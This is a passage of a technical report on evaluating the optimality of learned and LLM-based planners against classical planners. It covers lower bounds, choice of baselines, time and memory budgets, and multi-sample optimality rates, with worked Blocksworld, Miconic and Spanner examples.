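The bound h, the sum of the tiles' distances from home, limits which boards the generator can produce. If tiles 1 and 2 are in each other's places in the top row, each is one cell from home and together they add 2 to h. Neither can pass the other inside the row, so one has to leave it and come back. Any solution therefore takes more moves than h, and the generator will never produce such a board. Cheng and Ling call this missing challenge "mandatory heuristic retreat" and say that boards with it need an exact search. Every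 board in their test set can be solved by moving a tile closer to home with every move. Sliding puzzles in general also require the solver to recognize when it has to move a tile away from home, and a planner that is bad at this could still do well on their test set.

The same construction can work in other domains. It needs a function that is zero at the goal and that no action can lower by more than the action's cost. Pereira and colleagues call these properties goal awareness and consistency, and LeanPlan proves both for each of its heuristics. The generator must also be able to move backwards, which is easy in Blocksworld because a release undoes a lift. In Sokoban, no action undoes a push, so the generator would have to pull boxes instead.

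### When the optimum stays unknown

Some instances will have no proved optimum even after several solvers have run for a long time. LeanPlan left more than two thirds of the 900 competition tasks unsolved. An evaluator can still often tell whether a particular plan is optimal, because a plan whose cost equals a proved lower bound is optimal even if every solver timed out.

Pereira and colleagues' heuristic for Miconic, the elevator domain, gives a lower bound on plan cost. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, one to board and one to leave, and each passenger already on board needs one. The lift must also visit every floor where someone has to get on or off, apart from the floor it is on, and each of these floors adds one move because the lift can reach any floor in a single action. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, Ann waits at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and Ben waits at floor 3 to go to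 floor 4. The bound is 2·2 + 3 = 7. Visiting floors 2, 3 and 4 in order takes three moves, two boardings and two departures, so this plan also has cost 7 and must be optimal.

If Ben wants to go to floor 2 instead, the bound drops to 2·2 + 2 = 6, but the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice, so the optimum is 7. An evaluator with only the bound and a seven-action plan would know only that C* is 6 or 7.

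An A* search that runs out of time also gives a lower bound on C*, because the smallest g + h on its open list can't exceed C*. This bound is worth saving, though most evaluators discard it. In Blocksworld, if the hand is empty at the start and at the end, the optimal cost is even, so a bound of 29 can be raised to 30.

If an instance has a lower bound of 38 and a best known plan of length 42, a learned planner's plan of length 46 is 4 to 8 steps longer than optimal. The evaluator can report that range and calculate a range for the optimality rate of the whole test set in the same way.

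Suppose a test set has 100 instances and the solver finishes 60 of them. The learned planner returns an optimal plan on 50 of those 60. On the other 40, it returns 25 valid plans and fails 15 times. Any number of those 25 plans could be optimal, so the planner's optimality rate is between 50% and 75%.

Bounds on the optimal costs can narrow the range for the share of optimal plans. If 10 of the 25 plans match a proved lower bound, they are optimal and the minimum rises to 60%. If LAMA has found lower-cost alternatives to 5 others, those 5 are not optimal, even if LAMA's plans aren't either, and the maximum falls to 70%.

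Leaving out the 40 unsolved instances would give a rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%. The rate on the full set would be lower than that even if all 25 uncertain plans were optimal.

### Measuring against the best plan found

A common substitute for C* is the lowest-cost plan that any planner in the comparison found. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in *BiPOP* to compare planners for a two-armed robot. They measure a plan by its number of parallel steps, counting simultaneous actions as one step. A method's "optimality gap" on a task is its number of steps minus the smallest number for any method that solved the task. They don't claim that this smallest number is optimal. Their own system, BiPOP, runs a temporal planner for up to 25 seconds per task and returns the best plan found by then, without proving it optimal.

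This gap depends on which methods are compared. Suppose a task can be done in 10 steps, and two methods need 14 and 16. Their gaps are 0 and 2, although the true gaps are 4 and 6. If a third method finds a 10-step plan, the first two gaps become 4 and 6, even though neither method has changed. The best method on a task always has a gap of zero, however poor its plan is, including when it is the only one to solve the task. Chu and colleagues label a gap of zero as optimal in the chart of their results, but their data can't establish that.

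The first two methods differ by 2 steps whichever reference the evaluator subtracts, so a reader can still see which method's plans were shorter on the same task. With ratio scores, the choice of reference can distort even this comparison. Seipp's *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* gives an example using the competition's satisficing score, in which the reference is the lowest-cost plan known, including the contestants' plans.

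| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on task 1 (independent reference 2) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost on task 2 (independent reference 6) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total score if only A and B enter | 1.4 | 1.3 | |
| Total score if C enters too | 0.65 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Without C, the lowest-cost plan for task 2 has cost 4, and A outscores B. Adding C, whose plan has cost 1, lowers A's and B's scores on that task so much that A's advantage there no longer makes up for its loss on task 1. B then outscores A, although neither has produced a different plan.

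Seipp recommends getting high-quality references from domain-specific solvers. The International Planning Competition has tried to do this since at least 2008, when it planned to use such solvers in its *Evaluation schema* for the satisficing tracks and allowed the best plan by a competitor or organiser only where they weren't feasible. By 2023, Taitler and colleagues had optimal reference plans for most instances and needed a participant's plan as the reference in very few cases. The organisers later published the reference plans and bounds, so anyone testing on those tasks can start from them.

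An evaluation of learned planners can do the same on a smaller scale. The evaluator runs the reference solvers first, fixes the reference cost of each instance, and labels it as proved optimal or only best known. If a planner later beats an unproved reference, its gap on that instance is negative, and the report should show it as negative, because lowering the reference would change the other planners' scores.

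### Length and cost

When actions differ in cost, the shortest plan may not have the lowest cost. Suppose a van can reach a shop by a toll road, which takes one drive action with a cost of 10, or through a village, which takes two drive actions with a cost of 3 each. The village route has more actions but a total cost of 6, so it is the optimal plan under, for example, the rules for the numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition (2026).

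A solver that reads the costs will return C* = 6. If the evaluator then counts the actions in the learned planner's plan and subtracts C*, the optimal plan gets a gap of 2 − 6 = −4. This mistake is easy to spot because a gap can't be negative. It is harder to notice if the costs are close to 1, or if the evaluator runs a solver that ignores costs and compares the learned planner with the shortest plan when the task is to find the lowest-cost one.

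Several domains from the 2023 competition have zero-cost actions. Folding, a simplified version of a protein-folding problem, uses long sequences of them to verify that the fold is correct. Two optimal plans in such a domain can have very different lengths. To measure length there, the evaluator needs to set every action's cost to 1 and run the solver again, because the C* from the original file is the lowest total cost, not the smallest number of actions. LeanPlan accepts only tasks in which every action costs 1.

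The learned planner has to be given the same objective that the evaluator minimises. Cheng and Ling asked their models for a shortest complete sequence of moves, and Chu and colleagues asked for the fewest parallel steps. A plan with the fewest parallel steps can contain more actions than necessary, for example if one arm does extra work to save the other arm time. Such a plan would have a gap of zero in parallel steps and a positive gap in actions.

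## Choosing the planners to compare with

A cost ratio of 1.2 may be excellent in one domain and worthless in another. To judge it, the evaluator needs to know both the optimal cost C* and how other planners perform on the same instances. A fair study includes at least four planners for comparison: an optimal solver, a strong satisficing planner, a simple hand-written rule for the domain, and the planner that produced the training data.

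### The optimal solver as yardstick and as competitor

When an optimal solver is used only to supply C*, its running time doesn't matter. The evaluator can run it for a week, run several solvers, or use a program that works in only one domain. Slaney and Thiébaux's software page, *Blocks World*, offers one such program, BWOPT, which finds optimal Blocksworld plans for up to about 150 blocks. BWOPT is a good source of C*, but it would be an unfair competitor to planners that have only the PDDL files to work from.

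When the optimal solver is one of the planners being compared, it gets the same time and memory as the others, and its coverage is measured too. Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on 90 Blocksworld tasks, of which it solved 20. The optimal solver Scorpion solved 6 with blind search, 11 with LM-cut and 11 with its recommended configuration.

Confusing the two roles can be unfair to the solver. Bohnet and colleagues list a Blocksworld instance with an optimal cost of 106. Gemini 3 Pro returned a plan with 106 actions, LAMA returned one with 186, and A* with LM-cut returned no plan. This doesn't show that Gemini is better at optimal planning than A*, because A* had to rule out every plan shorter than 106 actions, while Gemini only had to find a good plan, without proving anything about it. Katz and colleagues point out that A* spends most of its effort showing that no better plan exists,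 which makes it a very poor choice when any valid plan will do.

Treating the solver's overnight run as a competitor can also be unfair to the learned planner. Suppose the solver finishes 40 of 100 test instances with five minutes per instance, and 90 when run overnight. With five minutes per instance, the learned planner returns 45 plans that match a proved C*. It beats the solver 45 to 40 under the same time limit, but loses 45 to 90 to the overnight run. Both solver figures belong in the results, but only the 40 should be compared with the learned planner's 45.

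### "Parity with classical planners"

Corrêa and colleagues, whose 360 newly generated tasks were mentioned earlier, give the most detailed comparison between language models and classical planners. They report the number of tasks each one solved.

| Planner | Kind | Solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 |
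| DecStar | Classical | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 |
| LAMA | Classical | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu is a satisficing planner, despite sharing a name with the optimal planner Scorpion.

Whether GPT-5 matches classical planners depends on which planner it is compared with. In an earlier version of the study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used LAMA as the only classical planner and found GPT-5 on a par with it. But Scorpion Maidu solved 29 more tasks than GPT-5, and DecStar solved 22 more.

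The near-tie with LAMA also hides large differences between domains, each of which has 45 tasks.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | +30 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | +20 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | −6 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | −6 |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | −7 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | −20 |

GPT-5 solves 50 more tasks than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack, but 49 fewer across five other domains. Without Spanner and Childsnack, LAMA would lead by 171 to 122. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu likewise depends on Childsnack.

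In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there, and each spanner works only once. One of LAMA's two heuristics works on a simplified task without delete effects, so a used spanner stays usable and one is enough for all the nuts. LAMA can therefore walk past spanners it will need. The longest plan it found in Spanner has 21 actions, although the tasks have up to 474 spanners. A person would solve every instance by picking up every spanner on the way.

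That habit also shows why coverage doesn't measure closeness to C*. With ten spanners and four nuts, a worker who collects every spanner wastes six actions, and VAL still accepts the plan. GPT-5 could therefore have solved its 45 out of 45 tasks with optimal plans or with plans full of unnecessary pick-ups. Corrêa and colleagues chart the lengths of the models' plans, but they sort each model's plans separately, so two plans at the same point on the chart may solve different tasks.

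Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the study, so the results don't show how later models would do. Classical planners are changing too. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a heuristic that a language model wrote for any domain. A planner using it solved 368 of 720 Learning Track tasks, while the best of 19 existing heuristics in Scorpion solved 352. A claim of parity should include the names and versions of the planners on both sides.

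### First plans and improved plans

LAMA can serve as two baselines, depending on whether the evaluator stops it at its first plan or lets it keep improving that plan. Coverage is the same either way, because LAMA starts improving only once it has a plan, but plan length can differ a great deal.

Corrêa and colleagues stopped LAMA after its first round, which is reasonable in a study of coverage. In a study of plan quality, though, beating only LAMA's first plan means beating a search that wasn't designed to find short plans. The evaluator should save LAMA's first plan and its best plan at the time limit, and compare the learned planner's plans with both.

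Readers can't tell from a planner's name alone what it was configured to do. Fast Downward can be an optimal, satisficing or agile planner depending on its settings, so Katz and colleagues ask for the full configuration. They also warn against using Pyperplan, a popular planner that its developers wrote for teaching, so outperforming it is not evidence of outperforming classical planning.

The learned planner also needs to be chosen carefully. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) tests one trained network in two ways, by letting it choose each action directly and by using it as the heuristic in a weighted A* search. Only the first is a learned planner in this report's sense. If the second returns shorter plans, some of the improvement comes from the search.

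### A hand-written rule for Blocksworld

The simplest useful baseline in Blocksworld is a version of the table-first rule that leaves correctly placed blocks where they are. A block is *misplaced* if it, or any block beneath it, rests on something the goal rules out. The rule puts every misplaced block on the table, working from the top of each tower down, and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Its plans are never more than twice as long as an optimal plan.

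Let m again be the number of blocks and q the number that are not misplaced. Gupta and Nau's lower bound of m − q moves holds because every plan must move each misplaced block at least once. If a block b is misplaced, then b or some block beneath it rests on the wrong thing and has to move. If that block is beneath b, the hand can't lift it until b is out of the way, so b has to move in either case. Each move takes two actions, a lift and a release, so C* ≥ 2(m − q).

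The rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final place. It never moves any other block, because everything above a misplaced block is misplaced too. Its plan therefore has at most 4(m − q) actions, which is at most twice C*.

The guarantee depends on leaving the other blocks alone. Suppose a tower of 50 blocks is already correct and the goal is to add one loose block on top. The optimal plan has two actions, and the rule finds it. A planner that first dismantles the whole tower needs 49 moves to take it apart and 50 to rebuild it with the new block on top. At two actions per move, that is 198 actions. Almost any learned planner will look good on such instances if this cruder version is the baseline.

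On random instances, the rule usually does much better than its worst case. Slaney and Thiebaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, tested several fast methods of this kind and found average ratios well below 2. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011), citing their experiments, reports an average ratio of about 1.22 for the rule they call unstack-stack. An average ratio of 1.22 on similar instances is therefore no evidence that a learned planner has learned more than this rule.

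Slaney and Thiébaux also conjecture that, as random instances grow, the simplest method becomes as good on average as an optimal planner. Gupta and Nau show that the shortest plan has m − q + r moves, where r is the smallest number of extra moves to the table needed to break all the deadlocks. In a large random instance, nearly every block starts on another block and has to end up on another, so the simplest method moves nearly every block twice. For the shortest plan to be nearly as long, r must approach m − q, which means that even the shortest plan moves almost every block to the table first. If the conjecture holds, a learned planner could have a ratio of 1.02 on large random instances by following the simplest method, and still never find a shortest plan.

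The rule's average from another study can't replace running it on the actual test set, because its ratio varies with the instances. The ratio was 1 on one of the twelve-block families described earlier and 2 on the other. On Bohnet and colleagues' 50-block instance with an optimum of 22, the rule needs at most 24 actions, so a learned planner that returns 24 is no better than the rule. Counting the instances on which the learned planner finds a shorter plan than the rule is also useful, because two planners can have the same average for different reasons.

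Slaney and Thiébaux's later paper, *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), offers domain-specific algorithms for this kind of comparison. The rule would also have solved all 45 Blocksworld tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, where LAMA solved 28, and any claim about Blocksworld coverage should mention this.

### The planner that produced the training data

A planner trained to imitate another planner's plans inherits that planner's habits. If the training plans are 30% longer than necessary, a perfect imitator will also be 30% over the optimum. The evaluator can separate the two causes by running the original planner, the teacher, on the test instances as well. With a learned plan of length L and a teacher's plan of length T,

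L / C* = (L / T) · (T / C*).

Suppose the optimal plan has 20 actions, the teacher's plan has 26 and the learned planner's has 28. The learned planner's cost ratio is 1.4, of which the teacher accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the learned planner for about 1.08, so better training plans would probably help more than a larger network. If the learned planner instead returned 24 actions, its ratio would be 1.2, still well above the optimal ratio of 1 but better than its teacher's 1.3.

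Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer on optimal plans, so T equals C* and any gap comes from Searchformer rather than its training plans. The example solutions that come with the 2023 Learning Track, however, are suboptimal. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* gives their lengths alongside the planners' results, so readers can see whether a planner improves on the examples even if nobody has computed C*.

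### Planners that learn rules for a whole domain

The Blocksworld rule is a *generalised plan*, a single procedure that solves every instance of a domain. A generalised planner is designed to learn such a procedure from small training instances. This kind of planner is a demanding baseline for a language model because it has also learned the domain but runs without a large network.

Moose, mentioned earlier for pruning optimal searches, is a recent example. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learns. Moose takes the goals of a training instance one at a time and finds an optimal plan for each. It then works backwards through the plan, records which facts the remaining actions need, and replaces object names with variables. In the paper's example, a robot fetches a cake from the backyard and puts it down in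 the kitchen. The last action gives the rule "if you are holding x where x belongs, put it down". The last two give "if you are holding x and it belongs elsewhere, go there and put it down". The four-action plan yields four rules. On a new instance, Moose repeatedly applies the matching rule that needs the fewest actions to reach a goal.

Chen and colleagues tested Moose on eight domains where finding some plan is easy, after removing route-finding from two of them. Moose solved an average of 719.6 of the 720 tasks over five training runs, while LAMA solved 558. In Rovers, the training instances had at most 36 objects and the test instances had up to 596. If a language model solves most of the tasks in such a domain, a short list of learned rules can do the same.

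Moose's plans were shorter than LAMA's in five domains and longer in Gripper, Logistics and Satellite. Gripper shows the weakness of learning from one goal at a time. A robot that delivers one ball per trip needs 4n − 1 actions for n balls, so ten balls take 39 actions, ten more than the optimum. When Chen and colleagues let Moose learn from several goals together, its plans improved in seven of the eight domains, but applying the larger set of rules took longer.

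The optimal planner SymK solved about 183 of 240 tasks when Moose's rules narrowed its search and 154 without them, while Scorpion solved 140. Chen and colleagues prove that this method keeps an optimal plan for every instance of a domain if there are enough training instances and the domain meets two conditions. First, a planner must be able to achieve the goals one by one in any order, using a shortest plan of limited length for each. Second, some choice of order and of shortest plans for the single goals must add up to a shortest plan for all of them. The second condition can fail even if the first holds, as in their counterexample, where each of two goals takes two steps and achieving them in turn takes four, but another route reaches both in three. The proof can also require exponentially many training instances in the size of the domain description, so the guarantee doesn't cover the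 trained system in practice.

Blocksworld fails the first condition. If the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c, a planner that first puts a on b has to take a off to move b onto c, and it finishes with a on the table. Chen and colleagues tried this one-goal-at-a-time procedure with random goal orders on 38 competition domains. None of the 35 Blocksworld attempts produced a valid plan, whereas in 13 other domains every completed attempt did. The hand-written rule is therefore still the better baseline in Blocksworld.

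### Should planners without guarantees compete with planners that have them?

Katz and colleagues argue that a planner should be compared with planners that give the same guarantees. They consider comparisons between programs built for different problems less meaningful, and they object to directly comparing a planner that can return invalid plans with one that can't, unless a validator checks the plans. Corrêa and colleagues follow this advice by checking every language model's plan with the validator VAL.

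Katz and colleagues also present the opposing view, under the heading "Utility Beats Guarantees". Many practical systems use heuristics and check the result afterwards. Users care whether a system produces good plans with an acceptable amount of computation, so comparing only planners with identical guarantees seems too rigid. On this view, a comparison is fair if the planners have equal budgets and researchers report failures honestly.

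Katz and colleagues reply that checking works only if the planner produces valid plans often enough. If a sample is valid with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to get a valid plan, and p can shrink quickly as plans get longer. For example, a model that gets each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would need about 3 samples for a 100-action plan and about 23,000 for a 1,000-action plan. Katz and colleagues therefore ask authors to report how many samples the validator accepts, and to check that success doesn't come from overlap with the training data.

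Corrêa and colleagues' results weaken this reply for the models they tested. Several valid plans had more than 500 steps, and each model had only one attempt per task, so the error rate per action was probably well below 1% on those tasks. The reply still matters for domains such as Rovers, where GPT-5 solved 14 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that it is more efficient to have a language model write a planner once, test it and reuse it than to have the model plan every instance from scratch. They note that GPT-5 approached LAMA's coverage only with vastly more computation, although they concede that the strategies models propose are wrong in some domains. A planner that the same model has written for the domain is therefore a useful extra baseline. If it performs as well as the model does when planning directly, there is little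 reason to run the model on every instance.

The case for utility is strong for coverage, because VAL can check any plan the model returns. It doesn't carry over to optimality, because a user can sample until a plan is valid but has no quick test for whether that plan is optimal. The best available procedure is to draw many plans and keep the shortest valid one, which makes the model a satisficing planner that improves its answer over time. The natural comparison is then with LAMA run to the full time limit, and the optimal solver is needed mainly to supply C*.

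## Setting time, memory and sampling budgets

In the optimal track of the 2011 planning competition, the planner Gamer had solved 81 tasks after 896 seconds. It solved 59 more in the next 163 seconds and had solved 148 by the end of the half hour. Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya explain in *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition* that in many domains Gamer used half of its time to build a large table of costs before searching forward from the initial state. If the organisers had stopped every planner after fifteen minutes, Gamer would have solved little more than half as many tasks.

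### What extra time buys

An optimal solver spends most of its time proving that its plan is optimal. The number of states that A* has to rule out usually multiplies as plans get longer, so extra time solves fewer and fewer additional tasks. The 2011 planner based on LM-cut solved 167 of 280 tasks within half an hour, about two thirds of them within 30 seconds. A planner can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. The LM-cut planner used less than 1 GB on average, so time was its main constraint, but Gamer used several times as much memory.

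A satisficing planner such as LAMA uses extra time to shorten its plan. On one 2011 task it found 18 plans, one after another.

A learned planner that writes a single plan stops when the plan is complete, so extra time doesn't help it, though that time could be used to draw more samples. Its effective limit is the number of tokens it may write. In the Blocksworld study by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each action of the optimal plan, and its failures clustered at high token counts. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, a newer Gemini model sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. At 47 tokens per action, a planner would reach that limit at about 1,400 actions. The longest valid plan in Bohnet and colleagues' tables, for a Blocksworld task rewritten as a graph puzzle, has 1,284 actions.

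### Where the half hour comes from

Most planning studies allow 30 minutes per task because the International Planning Competition does. The competition was already using this limit in 2006, when the argument was that small differences in speed often come from programming tricks, so a planner's exact time doesn't matter much if it finishes within the limit. The 2008 competition made this an explicit rule for its satisficing tracks, scoring planners on plan quality and counting a plan found in one second the same as one found in 29 minutes.

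The memory limit has changed more often. It was 6 GB in 2011 and 4 GB in 2014, according to Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey's *What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part*. By 2023 it was 8 GB, and many studies since then, including the one by Corrêa and colleagues, give classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB on one processor core. The 2014 competition introduced the agile track, for applications that need a plan quickly.

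Howe and Dahlman (2011), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, tested whether a 30-minute limit is fair. They ran 13 planners on 2,057 problems and recorded how long each success took. The median was below five seconds for every planner, and they concluded that any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results. When they moved the planners to a machine with less than half the processor speed and half the memory, no planner lost more than about 5% of the problems it had solved.

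These findings are reassuring about the planners and problems of that time, but they may not apply to later ones. In 2011, several of the best satisficing planners were still solving new tasks near the end of the half hour, and Gamer's score depended heavily on the second half of that time. Switching to a faster processor is also a much smaller change than switching from a processor core to a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Corrêa and colleagues tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over a hundred times what the classical planners had.

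The 2023 Learning Track of the International Planning Competition gave learned and classical planners the same limits. According to the competition's *IPC 2023* presentation of the track, each planner had one processor core and no GPU, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB per task. Training was limited separately to 24 hours and 32 GiB per domain. The organisers used LAMA to find reference plans, with a separate budget of eight hours and 32 GiB.

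### Four Blocksworld series with a 60-second limit

Bohnet and colleagues limited LAMA and A* with LM-cut to 60 seconds per instance. They ran both planners and Gemini 3 Pro on four series of Blocksworld instances and used a formula to calculate the optimal plan costs. The High Towers series has 12 towers and one target block, and its towers grow to almost a thousand blocks. In Harvest, every tower contains one target and the number of towers grows. Interleaved Harvest puts two targets in each tower. The Grand Challenge increases the tower height, the number of towers and the number of targets together.

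According to the paper's abstract, the models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision". The appendix gives the following counts for the standard Blocksworld version of the tasks.

| Series | Instances | Gemini valid | Gemini optimal | LAMA valid | LAMA optimal | A* with LM-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
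| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 174 | 61 | 43 | 24 | 15 | 1 |

Gemini's optimality rate over the four series is 25% (43 of 174), or 70% (43 of 61) among valid plans. The claim of near-perfect precision holds for the Grand Challenge and High Towers, where all 29 valid plans are optimal, but not for the two Harvest series, where 14 of the 32 valid plans are optimal.

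According to the main text, Gemini solved about 58% of the instances in both interleaved and standard Harvest, and solved 10% of the interleaved and 21% of the standard ones optimally. The two optimal figures match the appendix counts as shares of all instances attempted (5 of 50 and 9 of 43). The 58% does not match, because the appendix lists valid plans for only 18 of 50 interleaved instances (36%) and 14 of 43 standard ones (33%). These two success rates are close to each other, as the main text reports.

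The text also says that A* with LM-cut failed on every instance, but according to the appendix it solved the smallest High Towers instance, whose optimal plan has five actions. The result is still very poor, and it is unclear whether a longer time limit would have changed it.

A larger budget probably wouldn't have changed much for LM-cut. In the smallest Grand Challenge instance, which has 50 blocks, a planner has to clear away ten blocks before it can put b3 on b16, and the optimal cost is 22. LM-cut's estimate leaves out most of the put-downs, because the hand always stays empty in its simplified task. When A* reaches a state where nine of the ten covering blocks have been cleared, at a cost of 18, the simplified task needs only three more actions: lift the last covering block, lift b3 and stack it. So g + h is at most 21, and A* has to explore this state before it can prove that 22 is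 optimal.

There are at least 5⁹ such states, or about two million, because each of the nine blocks could have gone to the table or onto any of the four towers without a target, all at the same cost. In 2009, Helmert and Domshlak's A* explored roughly 940 states per second on a nine-block instance, and at that speed two million states would take 35 minutes. Processors are faster now, but a state with 50 blocks takes much longer to evaluate than one with nine.

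A heuristic that counts two actions for every block that still has to move is exact on this instance. With it, A* would go almost straight to the goal if it breaks ties by choosing the state with the lowest h. The failure is therefore evidence about LM-cut, and only weak evidence about optimal planning. In the Grand Challenge, Harvest and High Towers, Gemini was optimal on 38 of the 124 instances, while a short program that clears each target and then builds the goal tower would be optimal on all of them.

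A longer limit would probably have helped LAMA more. In High Towers, the number of blocks is a more likely cause of its failures than the explosion of the search space that Bohnet and colleagues blame, because the planner only has to dismantle one tower from the top. Before it searches, LAMA lists every concrete action, and Blocksworld with n blocks has about 2n² of them. LAMA solved the High Towers instance with about 370 blocks and failed on the next, which had about 600 blocks and 720,000 actions. In the Grand Challenge it failed on instances with about 450 blocks or more. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, which allowed 30 minutes per task, LAMA found a Blocksworld plan of 1,194 actions. The search itself seems to be the problem in the Harvest series, where LAMA failed at fewer than 200 blocks and its last plans were already 50% or more above the optimum.

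The 60-second limit applied only to the classical planners. Bohnet and colleagues report Gemini's reasoning tokens but not its running time, and they name no hardware for the classical planners. If Gemini writes 100 tokens per second and uses 47 per action, 60 seconds would be enough for an optimal plan of about 128 actions. Under that limit, its 16 successes in the Grand Challenge would fall to 9, compared with 7 for LAMA. The assumed speed isn't unfair, given that GPT-5.2 averaged 102 seconds on Blocksworld tasks in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026).

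The interleaved series is the most informative comparison because it requires the planner to choose an order. With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA's plans were optimal, at 84 and 106 actions, while Gemini's had 110 and 132. Gemini's plans were shorter from 12 towers to 20, where LAMA's plan had 614 actions, Gemini's had 302 and the optimum was 238. LAMA shortens its plans as it runs, so a 30-minute run could change the number of towers at which Gemini's plans become shorter.

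### Plansformer and "200x faster"

Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022), in *Plansformer*, fine-tuned a language model for program code on solved planning tasks from four domains. They report that Plansformer took an average of 0.06 seconds per task, while Fast Downward, which they ran with A* and LM-cut to find optimal plans, took 10.28 seconds. They describe their model as 200 times faster, but these averages give a factor of about 170.

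The tasks were tiny, with two to five blocks in Blocksworld and two to five disks in Towers of Hanoi. Five blocks can be in only 866 states, including those in which the hand holds a block, and five disks on three pegs can be in only 243. Even at the speed of Helmert and Domshlak's A*, exploring all of them takes less than a second, so search can't explain 10 seconds in these two domains. Either the larger state spaces of Grippers and Driverlog pulled the average up, or most of the time went into something other than search. The two explanations can't be separated because the solver's time appears only as one average over all four domains.

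Start-up is the most likely other source of Fast Downward's running time. For every task, Fast Downward launches as a new program, reads two PDDL files and translates them before it starts searching. On a tiny instance, that can take longer than the search. A language model usually loads once and then answers thousands of tasks. If the clock started after loading, or if the model processed several tasks at a time and the evaluators divided the total by the number of tasks, a user with one task would wait longer than 0.06 seconds. The hardware also differed, since the model ran on GPU nodes and Fast Downward runs on an ordinary processor.

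The larger difference is that Fast Downward's 10.28 seconds include a proof that no shorter plan exists. Plansformer returned an invalid plan for about 16% of tasks and did not prove that its valid plans were optimal. To get a valid plan every time, a user could check Plansformer's output with VAL and run Fast Downward whenever the check fails. The average time would then be 0.06 + 0.164 × 10.28, or about 1.75 seconds plus the checks, so the speed-up would fall from 170 to about six. A user who needs a guarantee of optimality has to run Fast Downward on every task and saves no time.

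Speed comparisons are more useful when the baseline is also meant to find any plan quickly. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* compares PlanGPT with A* and with a greedy search that returns the first plan it finds, using a 300-second limit. Across seven domains, PlanGPT solved 79% of tasks, A* 46% and greedy search 88%. Greedy search also had the best total score for speed, although PlanGPT did much better in Floortile, solving 97% of tasks compared with 34% for greedy search. With only A* as a baseline, PlanGPT would have looked like a clear advance on classical planning.

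Average times also depend on the time limit if they include runs that hit it. *SafeGen-LLM* reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld tasks, while Fast Downward solved 13 with a 300-second limit and averaged 218.4 seconds. Counting its 35 failures as 300 seconds each and its 13 successes as zero gives an average of 218.75 seconds, so the reported figure comes almost entirely from the limit. With a 30-minute limit and no further successes, the same planner would have averaged about 1,300 seconds. The study's Grippers tasks follow the same pattern, with seven successes and an average of 255.8 seconds. The instances were also deliberately hard for classical planners, so neither the coverage nor the times describe typical tasks.

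An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting coverage separately and giving the median time of the successful runs. For a planner like LAMA, which is designed to run until the limit, the useful figures are the times of its first plan and its last improvement.

### What extra samples buy

A language model that samples its output can produce a different plan each time, and the user can keep the shortest valid one. If each sample is optimal with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is optimal is

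1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sampled plan is optimal with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is optimal is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 plans for each Searchformer task. With that many samples, a model that finds an optimal plan 5% of the time with one sample would find one 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, of the time, so an optimality rate means little without the number of samples. The user doesn't need to know C* to benefit, because the shortest valid plan in the batch is optimal whenever the batch contains an optimal plan.

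The 96% is usually too optimistic because p differs between instances. A 5% optimality rate measured with single samples gives only the average of p, and very different distributions of p can have the same average.

| Where the 5% average comes from | Optimality rate with the best of 64 samples |
|---|---|
| Every instance has a 5% chance | 96% |
| Half the instances have a 10% chance, the other half none | 50% |
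| One instance in 20 is always optimal, the others never | 5% |

Separate random draws from the model are independent on a given instance, but the chance p that a draw succeeds varies between instances. A failure suggests that p is probably low for that instance, so across the test set, one failure makes another on the same instance more likely. For example, a model that always uses the table-first rule in Blocksworld will return much the same overlong plan 64 times. Corrêa and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.1 for most models, and 64 samples at that setting would often be near copies of one another. Plansformer used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs, and its two candidates often share most of their actions.

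The safe way to find the rate for k samples is to measure it. Suppose the evaluator draws n samples for an instance and m of them are optimal. The chance that a random batch of k out of those n contains at least one optimal plan is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

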